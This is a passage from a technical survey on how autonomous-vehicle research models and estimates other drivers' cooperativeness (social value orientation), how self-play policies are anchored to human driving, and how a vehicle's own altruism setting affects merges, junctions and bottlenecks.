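For a prosocial driver at 45 degrees and a braking measurement that may be off by 0.2 m/s², the estimate lies between about 39 and 50 degrees when $k = 1$. When $k = 0.1$, because the ramp car is still far away, the estimate can lie anywhere between −45 and 72 degrees, which covers both competitors and near-altruists. When $k = 0$, drivers of every type from egoist to near-altruist behave identically, so observing them for longer does not improve the estimate. Likewise, the belief filter leaves $\theta$ unchanged when the ramp car is too far back to affect anybody, because the cooperative and uncooperative predictions are identical.

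Schwarting and colleagues show this in a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle is 80 degrees. Before the cars affect each other, the estimate is inaccurate and very uncertain. It moves quickly to the true value as the autonomous vehicle nears the end of its lane, and drifts away again after the merge.

A vehicle needs to know whether the other driver will yield before it commits. It can wait for evidence, which may cause it to freeze, or act to produce some, as the ramp car in Hu and colleagues' example does by speeding up a little.

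Planners differ in whether they account for the benefit of moves that reveal information about other drivers. One method that Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so it never gives anything up to learn about a driver. Another plans ahead for what it will and will not know. The second method performed better when drivers' parameters were independent, but no better when they were correlated. Sunberg and Kochenderfer add that their task did not require moves that sacrifice performance to gather information, so it probably understates the difference.

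In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), the autonomous vehicle keeps a belief over whether a driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and chooses some of its moves to probe the driver and learn from the response. In an example with a crossing car, the three types start out equally likely. The belief leans towards aggressive after a probe, shifts towards neutral as the driver adjusts speed, and settles firmly on cooperative.

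The autonomous vehicle's moves are also meant to persuade the other driver to yield, which makes its final belief about that driver's cooperativeness ambiguous. Even an egoistic driver brakes for a car that has pushed into their path, to avoid a crash. To reveal cooperativeness, a probing move has to be mild enough that an uncooperative driver could safely ignore it.

Estimating a driver's behaviour online can change which gap an autonomous car merges into. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simulated car speeds up to merge ahead of one driver, judges from the response that this driver is aggressive, and instead merges ahead of a more conservative driver further back. When every driver is aggressive, the car keeps slowing down until it can merge. The drivers differ in their preferred following time, however,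 so the car is estimating caution rather than cooperativeness.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compares planners at an on-ramp where an approaching car may or may not yield. The proposed planner had no collisions in 20 runs and took 8.3 seconds on average, while a baseline collided in two of 20 runs and took 11.5 seconds. With so few runs, the proposed planner's true collision rate could still be above 10%. The researchers attribute the collisions to baselines that predict the other car's path from the autonomous vehicle's own plan and overestimate how cooperative the other car is. One likely reason for the overestimate is that drivers mostly merge where another driver has already made room. A model trained on recordings may therefore learn that merging makes other cars slow down, when often the slowing came first.

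### Leaving the inference to the network

A policy can also learn to respond to other drivers' types without explicitly estimating them. This requires no formula for how drivers behave, but the network must learn from rewards alone which small differences in motion matter.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, deliberately made it hard to infer a driver's type from its motion. Their simulated car turns across one lane into another at a junction without lights. Half the drivers on the main road are conservative and yield, and the other half are aggressive and do not. Before the car pulls out, the main clue is how far each driver closes up on the car ahead. Conservative drivers shrink the gap to between 0.5 and 0.8 of its original size, and aggressive drivers to between 0.4 and 0.7. Gaps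 between 0.5 and 0.7 of the original size are equally likely from either type, so two thirds of the gaps don't help tell them apart.

A policy with a memory of past observations did poorly when it had to infer each driver's type from rewards. Ma and colleagues trained a second network to classify drivers, using the true types supplied by the simulator, and gave its classifications to the policy. This raised the success rate by 140%, to about 20%, and a better classifier raised it to 30%. In most of the failures, the car was still waiting because the traffic was too dense for a safe turn. The gain was smaller when the classifier and the policy shared part of a network, probably because the two learning tasks interfered.

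A weakness of their policy is that it was trained with the true types and received estimates only in testing. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*, rebuilt the method for a similar junction with a classifier that was right 96% of the time. The classifier and the policy each worked well alone, but they often failed when combined. At 96% accuracy, a car that has to judge ten drivers gets at least one wrong about a third of the time, and a policy trained only on correct labels will pull out in front of an aggressive driver who has been mislabelled. Bouton and colleagues avoided this problem by training their policy on the belief, including its errors.

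Liu, Chang and colleagues infer driving style without labels. An encoder network compresses a car's recent path into two numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the path from them. Because the two numbers stay the same along the whole path, they come to represent lasting traits such as speed and following distance. A simple classifier could separate conservative from aggressive drivers with 98% accuracy from these numbers, compared with 60% for an earlier method whose decoder used only the current moment. A policy trained with the two numbers as inputs had a success rate within about 2 percentage points of that of a policy given the true driver types.

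The 98% makes the method look better than it is, because this simulation is much easier than Ma and colleagues'. Conservative drivers aim for 2.4 m/s and gaps of 0.5 to 0.7 m, and aggressive drivers for 3 m/s and gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 m, so the two kinds do not overlap. The training paths also came from traffic without the autonomous car, so they included no examples of a driver yielding to it. The encoder learned to recognise driving style, which predicts yielding here only because the simulator makes every conservative driver yield. The inferred trait would mislead a vehicle that encountered the egoistic but cautious driver whom Valiente and colleagues describe.

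The large self-play systems also leave the inference to the network. In *CounterPlay*, each driver's policy receives its past observations, so it could judge whether another car has been driving cautiously or aggressively, but it may not use them. Engineers have no explicit belief to inspect after a crash. They could adapt an explicit belief to a new city by changing its starting value, but an implicit one reflects the mix of drivers in training and may need retraining. A researcher could measure what such a policy misses by training a second copy that receives the other drivers' true weights, as Bouton and colleagues did for the ramp car, and comparing the two.

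## Checking the variable against human drivers

A simulated driver's cooperativeness stays constant because its programmers fixed it. For a single value to predict a human driver's behaviour as well, someone who readily makes room at one merge would have to do so at the next.

### Social value orientation in the laboratory

People differ in a lasting way in how they divide money. Schwarting and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which about 40% of people are individualistic (egoistic) and about 50% are prosocial. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (2022), De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra gave 495 people the slider measure every month for six months. Scores from different months correlated at 0.66 or more, and about 78% of the variation came from differences between people rather than changes within one person.

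The 40–50 split is approximate because it depends on the test. The study of 8,021 people mentioned earlier found only moderate agreement between the slider measure and the three-option test. Even a stable score may not match everyday behaviour. *Test Retest Reliability of the SVO Slider Measure and Other Psychometric Measures* found that SVO correlates only weakly with self-reported prosocial behaviour.

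### Whether the score predicts driving

Very few studies have measured both SVO and behaviour on the road in the same people. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Who goes first?*, knew of no earlier study testing whether road users' SVO affects the outcome of an encounter. They connected a driving simulator to a virtual-reality room, paired 32 drivers with 32 pedestrians, and had each pair meet 40 times. The pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus stop when the car was between 3 and 7 seconds away, either at a zebra crossing or at an unmarked spot. The researchers told everybody to imagine being late for an important meeting, and measured their SVO afterwards with the slider measure.

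The time gap and the presence of a zebra crossing largely determined who went first. Each extra second of gap multiplied the odds that the pedestrian crossed first by about 6.4. The difference between the driver's and pedestrian's SVO angles had no detectable effect (P = 0.74).

This is weak evidence against SVO because the estimate is imprecise. Within its margin of error, a 30-degree difference in SVO could add as much as 0.9 seconds to the gap or take 0.6 seconds off it. The participants' scores were also too similar. Drivers averaged 53.2 degrees and pedestrians 53.7, on a measure with a maximum of 61.4, and the sample included no individualists or competitors. Kalantari and colleagues gave the questionnaire after the encounters so that it would not influence the driving, accepting the risk that taking part might raise the scores.

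The pairs nevertheless differed consistently across both 20-minute blocks of the experiment, and the SVO score did not account for the differences. Differences between pairs made up about 43% of the variation left unexplained by the gap, the crossing and the other measured factors. If that figure was calculated in the usual way, a pair one standard deviation from the average behaved as if the gap were about 0.85 seconds longer or shorter. The study cannot show whether the differences came from the driver or the pedestrian, because nobody changed partners.

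Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026), in *Social values behind the wheel*, gave the slider measure to 947 drivers in the West Midlands, Athens and Valencia and asked how likely they would be to speed on various roads. Average angles were between 28 and 30 degrees in all three places, but the score's relationship to speeding differed in each. Drivers who admitted to habitual speeding said they would be more likely to speed in the scenarios. This link was weaker among more prosocial drivers in the West Midlands but stronger among them in Athens. The researchers suggest that prosocial drivers in some places may adapt to the traffic around them instead of keeping to the limit.

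In the survey, people in both the West Midlands and Athens who said that they let pedestrians cross and adjust their speed to help others overtake also said they would speed more. Courtesy and caution therefore did not go together, which supports Tian and colleagues' objection to putting all social behaviour on one axis. However, the survey recorded what people said, not how they drove, and speeding is different from refusing to yield.

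### Why merging drivers look competitive

Traffic recordings provide much more data, but they show only how people drove. Schwarting and colleagues estimated SVO angles for the drivers in their 92 recorded merges and found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others (P < 0.002).

The two groups probably contain the same kinds of people, since nearly everybody on the main lanes of a highway also joined it from a ramp. The same person probably looks competitive while merging and more accommodating a few minutes later.

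Waiting is also worse for a merging driver because the lane ends. Suppose waiting would delay the ramp driver by 6 seconds and save the main-lane driver 2. A ramp driver with any angle below 71.6 degrees would go first, even a fully prosocial one. If the model's reward understates the penalty for stopping at the end of the ramp, the model will wrongly attribute that choice to selfishness.

The choice of cases may add to the difference. Schwarting and colleagues compare merging drivers with "the drivers yielding to the merging car". That group excludes main-lane drivers who closed the gap and stayed ahead, so the comparison probably leaves out some of the least cooperative main-lane drivers.

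### Separating the driver from the situation

Recorded differences in yielding have two possible explanations. Drivers may differ in how cooperative they are, or they may be much alike and face different gaps, priorities and deadlines. Both can produce the same totals. Suppose that 60 out of 100 drivers yield in a certain kind of encounter. If each driver then has a second encounter of the same kind, the share who yield both times is

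$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is 0.6 and $\rho$ is the correlation between a driver's two decisions. If yielding depends entirely on the driver, $\rho$ is 1 and 60 drivers yield twice. If it depends entirely on circumstances that change between encounters, $\rho$ is 0 and 36 do.

Estimating $\rho$ requires several encounters per driver, but a recording of one stretch of road usually shows each driver in only one merge. A suitable experiment would have the same people drive on both the ramp and the main lane, with different partners, gaps and levels of urgency, and return on another day. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) notes that researchers still lack a measure of social preference that works across scenarios, which they need to compare the same driver in two situations.

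Yue, Abdel-Aty and Wang (2022) have already carried out part of this design in *Effects of connected and autonomous vehicle merging behavior on mainline human-driven vehicle*. They put 48 people in linked simulators, in groups of three that drove along the main lane while an automated car merged between the first and second drivers. Each group met several merging algorithms, which differed significantly in how they affected the human drivers' safety and comfort. However, the second driver normally slowed down and only rarely accelerated past the merging car, so it is hard to tell from these encounters who is cooperative. The study also did not measure social value orientation (SVO).

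To be useful in simulation, a driver's type has to hold only for one episode, often less than a minute, so it can combine a person's character with that day's hurry and mood. A low $\rho$ between separate encounters would therefore not invalidate the models. Changes within an encounter are a larger problem, and the estimated angle of the main-lane driver described earlier went from egoistic to prosocial and back within one merge. Even so, a single fixed angle per encounter gave about two thirds of the improvement that SVO brought to Schwarting and colleagues' predictions, and letting the angle change gave the rest. A constant type seems to be a useful approximation for a few seconds of driving, though that fixed angle was chosen with hindsight.

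### Counting violations of right of way

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, object to labelling drivers altruistic or egoistic from recorded driving, because how people drive depends heavily on how urgent the trip is. Under the SVO formula, a prosocial driver at 45 degrees who is late, and minds each of their own lost seconds twice as much as usual, yields like a driver at 26.6 degrees who is not in a hurry.

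One proposal is to judge drivers by how many times and how often they violate other people's right of way, for example by forcing their way into a lane. Right of way here includes both legal priority and road users' own sense of what they are entitled to. An observer can count violations without modelling what the driver wants, which avoids much of the guesswork in estimating an angle.

Urgency affects this measure too, because a driver who is late will probably cut in more often. The count also includes only right-of-way violations, so a main-lane driver who never lets anybody in from a ramp gets the same perfect score as one who always makes room. On the narrow street, where neither driver has priority, there may be nothing to count. The measure could identify drivers who take more than their share, but it does not show how much a driver gives up.

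Wang and colleagues built a violation index into the reward of a vehicle in the CARLA simulator. Their system increased the smallest time gap to other vehicles by 41.8% and average speed by 2.5%. The system also included a new way of predicting other drivers' intentions and a new training method, so the index's contribution to these gains is unclear.

### How often each type occurs

Drawing driver types uniformly gives a policy practice with many kinds of driver, but the mix may not match the one on the road. If prosocial drivers all had a laboratory score of 45 degrees and individualistic ones a score of 0, at least half of drivers would lose 2 seconds to save another driver 5, and the same half would lose 4 seconds to save 5. If a simulator draws the weight $c$ uniformly between 0 and 0.5, 43% of its drivers would make the first trade and 11% the second. Real scores are more spread out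 than two points, so the true shares probably lie between these sets of figures, if laboratory scores apply to driving at all.

The mismatch matters because a policy learns in training how strongly to act on what it observes. Suppose a vehicle trains where half of drivers yield and then drives in a city where a fifth do. It sees another car slow slightly, which drivers who will yield are four times as likely to do as drivers who won't. In training, a driver who slowed this way had an 80% chance of yielding, but in the city the chance is 50%. A policy that acts on the 80% figure will pull out too often.

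If training matched real driver frequencies exactly, the policy would rarely meet difficult drivers. A designer can instead train on a wide range of cooperativeness and weight the test results by how common each level is, but this still requires an estimate of the real frequencies.

### Fitting driver types to recorded traffic

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* obtains such an estimate from three recorded traffic datasets, NGSIM, HighD and Interaction. The particle filter described earlier fits eight parameters to each driver, and for merging these include the cooperation level $c$ of the Cooperative IDM. The program pools the particles from all drivers and uses them as the starting guess for the next round. Researchers can then draw simulated drivers from the final pool, each with an explicit value of $c$, and can also set $c$ by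 hand.

The pool can be misleading if few drivers meet a merging car. A driver who never meets one provides no evidence about $c$, so that driver's particles roughly keep their starting values, which are uniformly distributed. If only a fifth of drivers provide evidence, about 80% of the pool still reflects the original guess after one round, 33% after five and 11% after ten. The paper's realism check, which asked people to tell videos of real driving from generated ones, might miss this, because a car that seldom has to yield can look realistic with the wrong $c$. If the program used the rule as printed, with the arrival times swapped, the fitted values would not measure willingness to yield.

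Counting how often recorded drivers yield would be a useful cross-check. A Cooperative IDM driver yields when $c$ exceeds the ramp car's arrival time divided by the driver's own arrival time. If 70% of recorded drivers yield when this ratio is 0.5 and 30% yield when it is 0.8, then 30% of drivers have $c$ below 0.5, 40% have $c$ between 0.5 and 0.8, and 30% have $c$ above 0.8. Simulated drivers with this distribution of $c$ would yield as often as the recorded ones, even if the differences come from the drivers' circumstances, provided that the simulated encounters resemble the recorded ones.

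### Adding a little human driving to self-play

Other researchers leave driver types aside and push self-play towards human habits directly. Cornelisse and colleagues first train a small network, called the anchor, to imitate recorded driving, and then freeze it. A new policy learns by self-play with a simple reward of +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Its training loss also includes a penalty,

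$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right],$$

which grows as the policy $\pi$ departs from the anchor $\tau$ in the situations it meets. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the anchor pulls.

Policies trained with different amounts of recorded driving were each tested on 10,000 new Waymo scenes in which the other road users followed their recorded paths. The last row of results is for SMART, the imitation network, which was trained without self-play.

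| Method | Recorded driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

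Thirty minutes is about 200 scenes of nine seconds each, or 0.04% of the Waymo training set. With that much data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, and the share of those collisions with an impact above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the policy left the road more often, so the share of cars that reached their goal safely hardly changed. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate was still between 2.1% and 2.8%.

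The anchor also made driving more human-like. The policy's score on Waymo's realism metric, which compares simulated traffic with recordings, rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. SMART scored 0.755. In videos, the anchored cars keep longer gaps, do not cut in, and yield at junctions. They take 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for the plain self-play policy. Discounting makes the plain policy hurry, whereas people usually do not drive as fast as they can.

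The videos come from log replay, which cannot test negotiation. The demonstrations also show little of the variety among ordinary drivers, because they all come from the self-driving car in each scene, whose recordings Cornelisse and colleagues consider the best in quality.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchors self-play to a larger model trained on human driving. During training, this reference model receives the whole scene, while the policy receives only what is near its own car. The policy gets extra reward for actions that are likely under the reference model, and a KL penalty for departing from that model's probabilities.

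Realism rose from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741, compared with 0.766 for the best imitation model. The policy has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as that model, and simulates 212 scenes a second, while the imitation model simulates 22.5. Nearly all of the improvement came from the KL penalty, since extra reward for likely actions brought none by itself. The quality of the reference model mattered little, as a small one that scored 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732.

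Realism scores do not measure how well a car drives. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a simulated car drives straight on without touching the kerb but loses marks because the recorded car turned into a car park.

### Whether these methods keep a driver type

Of these three remedies, only the fitted driver model lets a researcher set how cooperative a driver is. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy takes as input the car's own state, its goal, the road and nearby road users. Chang and colleagues' version for pedestrians and cyclists adds an input for the kind of road user, but neither policy has an input for cooperativeness.

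Anchoring also models differences between drivers as randomness in each driver's behaviour. If half of recorded drivers yield in some situation, the anchor gives yielding a probability of 50%, and the policy learns to choose again at every decision. Its choices are still somewhat consistent over time, because braking changes the car's speed and so changes the situation at the next decision. But a researcher cannot set this policy to simulate a driver who will insist on going first.

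A designer could add a driver type to the reward and the inputs of an anchored policy. With Chang and colleagues' form of the KL penalty, and considering a single decision, the best policy for a driver with cooperativeness $c$ is

$$\pi_c(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\, e^{Q_c(o,a)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $Q_c$ is the value of each action to that driver, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the reference model yields half the time, and that yielding is worth 1 more than going to a cooperative driver and 1 less to an uncooperative one. At $\beta = 1$ the two drivers yield 73% and 27% of the time, but at $\beta = 5$ the figures are 55% and 45%. A stronger anchor brings each driver closer to typical human behaviour and leaves less difference between them, so the designer would have to repeat the single-change test at each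 setting of $\beta$ to check that the driver type still has an effect.

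## Setting the autonomous vehicle's own cooperativeness

A conditioned policy can drive in any style it practised in training, so somebody has to choose the style for the real vehicle. The manufacturer could fix one style for every road, or let the passenger choose, or let software adjust the style to traffic conditions. The vehicle could also estimate how cooperative each driver is and adjust its style in response.

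### One value for every road

In Killing and colleagues' narrow-street scenario, the most reliable fixed weight was $c = 0.3$, judged only by whether the autonomous car got through. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) looked for the value that works best for everyone on the road.

They simulated a highway with 20 human-driven cars and four autonomous ones, which send each other their sensor readings. One car starts on a ramp and has to merge or hit the barrier at the end, because no vehicle in this simulator can stop. Each autonomous car's reward is

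$$R = \cos\varphi\; r + \sin\varphi\,\left(\sin\theta\; R_{\text{AV}} + \cos\theta\; R_{\text{HV}}\right).$$

Here $r$ covers the car's own speed, distance and smoothness, and $\varphi$ is its SVO angle. $R_{\text{AV}}$ adds up how well the other autonomous cars are doing, and $R_{\text{HV}}$ does the same for human drivers, with nearer ones counting more. The angle $\theta$ sets the relative weight of the two groups, and Toghi and colleagues set it to 45 degrees so that they count equally. A successful merge adds a bonus about ten times as large as the other rewards, so $\varphi$ mostly sets how much weight a car gives that one merge.

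These are the results over 2,000 test episodes with a human driver on the ramp:

| Autonomous cars on the highway | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one altruistic | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All altruistic | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

The merge also failed in most episodes when the autonomous cars were all egoistic, and when they valued only each other's progress ($\theta = 90$ degrees). An autonomous car on the ramp took more risks than the simulated human, but it still failed to merge more than a third of the time among egoistic cars. Altruism raised the average distance travelled by both human-driven and autonomous cars, although some had to slow down to make room. Part of that gain probably comes from fewer crashes.

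Toghi and colleagues looked for the best angle by training separate policies at many angles from 0 to 90 degrees and scoring each policy by the average of its crash rate and failure rate. An intermediate angle did better than either extreme. Averaging makes little difference, because a failed merge is a crash in this simulator.

The simulation probably exaggerates the need for altruistic cars. Toghi and colleagues designed the scene so that no autonomous car could make room alone, which partly explains the single altruist's poor result. Their simulated human drivers follow the IDM with a following time of half a second, so their desired gap at 25 m/s is only 13.5 m. Unlike some real drivers, they never brake for a car on the ramp.

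Valiente and colleagues repeated the work with the aggressive, moderate and conservative drivers described earlier, and added a safety check that removes any action likely to cause an imminent collision. Altruistic cars had a larger advantage over egoistic ones when the human drivers were more aggressive. This is unsurprising, since conservative drivers leave gaps that a merging car can enter without help.

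Valiente and colleagues also trained altruistic cars in one kind of traffic and tested them in another. Cars trained among conservative drivers and tested among aggressive ones did worst. The researchers think these cars had learned to count on human drivers to make room. Training among moderate drivers or a mixture of all three types gave the most robust results. The study used one tuned angle for all the altruistic cars, so it doesn't show whether the best angle changes with the traffic. The human drivers in both studies are simulated.

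### Letting the passenger or the traffic decide

Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Learn2Drive*, trained a single network to control a car's acceleration at SVO angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The network's inputs are the SVO angle, the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed between them. The car's own goal is to accelerate and brake as little as possible, as a stand-in for saving energy. Its collective goal is to keep the human drivers behind it close to their desired speed.

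They tested the network in a simulated queue of five cars. The first car replays a recording from an experiment on a ring road in Arizona, the second is the autonomous car, and the other three follow the IDM.

| | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous car's energy indicator | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Change in its average speed | baseline | +68% | +72% |
| First follower's average speed | baseline | +51% | +55% |
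| Second follower's average speed | baseline | +43% | +47% |
| Third follower's average speed | baseline | +35% | +38% |

These gains look large because every percentage compares the altruistic car with the car at 0 degrees, rather than with an ordinary human driver in the same place. At 0 degrees, the autonomous car drives at only 1 to 2 m/s and lets the gap ahead grow from 12 m to 53 m, because accelerating uses energy. The altruistic car also gets its own passenger to their destination sooner, so a larger angle makes the car use more energy to go faster rather than give up its own progress for others. Part of the pattern comes from training, which penalised the network if the car's energy use did not rise with the angle or if the followers' speeds did not improve.

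Liu and colleagues suggest a larger angle in dense traffic and a smaller one on open roads, but they have not tested a controller that makes this adjustment. Going from 45 to 90 degrees raised the followers' speeds by only 3 or 4 points, so there seems to be little reason to go beyond 45 degrees in a queue like this one.

If passengers set their vehicle's cooperativeness, each has a reason to set it low. *Intersection Coordination of Mixed Autonomous and Human Vehicles with Heterogeneous Social Preferences* (Buckman, Pierson and colleagues) simulates a computer that assigns turns at a four-way junction. The computer starts with first come, first served, then swaps two consecutive cars if the swap raises both cars' utility under the social value orientation (SVO) formula.

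The average wait was 5.25 seconds without swaps, 4.94 seconds when every car was egoistic, and 4.07 seconds when every car was prosocial. In mixed traffic the egoistic cars gained more than the prosocial ones, although the prosocial ones lost little. A passenger who cares only about arriving early would therefore choose the egoistic setting, but if everybody did so, the average wait would be almost a second longer than if everybody chose the prosocial one. The computer also needs each car's angle, so a car could gain by declaring a lower angle than its real one. A manufacturer could prevent some of this by limiting the range that passengers can choose from.

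A prosocial setting can still leave some people worse off. When all the cars were prosocial, swaps in the crossing order tended to favour autonomous cars over human drivers. The computer has no information about a human driver's route and must reserve the whole junction for them, so letting an autonomous car go first often saves time.

### Altruistic cars at a bottleneck

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a stretch of highway where an on-ramp and an off-ramp are close together. A driver going straight through in the outer lane can stay there, among cars that are joining and leaving, or move to the inner lane. The delay in each lane grows with the number of cars that choose it. Selfish drivers spread out until neither choice is faster. By then too many have moved to the inner lane, because none of them considers the delay they cause others.

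Altruistic cars under central control can correct this by staying in the outer lane, but at first human drivers cancel out their effect. Suppose that 60 of every 100 through drivers would stay anyway, and that altruistic cars replace 10 of the 100. If all 10 stay, the outer lane becomes slightly slower, and human drivers move over until the delays are equal again. The outer lane still has 60 of the cars, 10 altruistic and 50 human, so total delay does not change. This continues until 60 of the 100 are altruistic and every human driver has moved over. After that, each additional altruistic car increases the number that stay.

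In Wang and colleagues' numerical example, total delay is flat up to a share of about 60%, falls to its minimum near 70%, and stays there. Between those two points, the altruistic cars are slower than the human drivers who moved over, so the altruistic cars' passengers lose time to reduce the total delay.

When the human drivers and the autonomous cars each have a variety of SVO angles, the improvement comes between about 75% and 80%, later than the 65% to 70% in a comparison with one type of each. Cars that weigh their own delay against everyone else's, instead of following central instructions, never reduce total delay to the minimum, however many there are.

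The gain is also small. With the coefficients that Wang and colleagues fitted to simulated traffic, raising the share of cars that stay from 60% to 70% lowers total delay by at most about 2%. They note that their formulas suit flowing traffic better than queues, so the results may not apply once the bottleneck is jammed.

### Taking advantage of cooperative drivers

An autonomous car's own cooperativeness setting affects fewer of its decisions when the car responds to each driver's estimated type. In the earlier two-driver game on a narrow street, a driver with weight $c$ should go when $c < 1 - 2q$, where $q$ is the probability that the other driver goes. At any setting of $c$ from 0 to 0.5, the car goes if it estimates $q$ at 5% and waits if it estimates $q$ at 90%. The setting changes the decision only when the estimate is between 25% and 50%.

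Even a car with a prosocial setting goes ahead of nearly every driver it recognises as cooperative and waits for nearly every driver who is not. This is defensible because somebody has to go first, and going when the other driver is about to stop saves time for both. But the same courteous people wait every time, while pushy drivers learn that pushing works. They would learn this much faster from a fleet of identical cars than from a few opportunistic human drivers.

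The evidence that driving software does this comes from simulation. Valiente and colleagues' cars came to rely on conservative drivers, and the merging car described earlier was designed to merge ahead of the more conservative driver. Neither study measured how real cooperative drivers fare, or whether they become less cooperative after many of these encounters.

A designer could let the estimate make the car more careful but never more assertive. The car would then treat a driver who seems cooperative as an average one, which can cause deadlock. In the version of the game where 40% of drivers go, a car with $c = 0.3$ would wait for everybody, so neither car would move when it met one of the 60% of drivers who also wait.

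### A vehicle that always gives way

The same inequality explains how people can take advantage of an autonomous car. If a human driver is sure that the car will wait, then $q = 0$ and the driver should go at any $c$ below 1, so even a considerate driver has no reason to stop. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) warn that human drivers and pedestrians could dominate the road if autonomous vehicles always act to avoid accidents. Their evidence comes from game-theoretic models and simulations.

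*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an online experiment in which participants bullied an autonomous car over right of way. They did so significantly less often after the researchers gave the car a driving policy that adapts to bullying and punishes it. The driving scenario was simplified, and participants did not risk a crash or an angry passenger, so the rate of bullying on real roads could be quite different.

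Acting unpredictably is a poor defence. If the autonomous car in the narrow-street game went at random 40% of the time, human drivers with $c$ below 0.2 would still go. With $c$ spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, these are 40% of drivers, and 16% of encounters would end in a crash. A real car's safety system would stop it from carrying out this threat, and people would soon learn that.

A punishment therefore has to delay the other driver without endangering anybody. This is hard in traffic, where it would also delay the cars behind. The researchers who ran the bullying experiment say future work should examine how punishment would interact with the hard-coded safety features of a production car. They also say their algorithm must become much more efficient before it can handle more complex behaviour.

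A prosocial setting could also attract deliberate attacks. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing how attackers can exploit prosocial controllers, and their own controller has no explicit defence against this.
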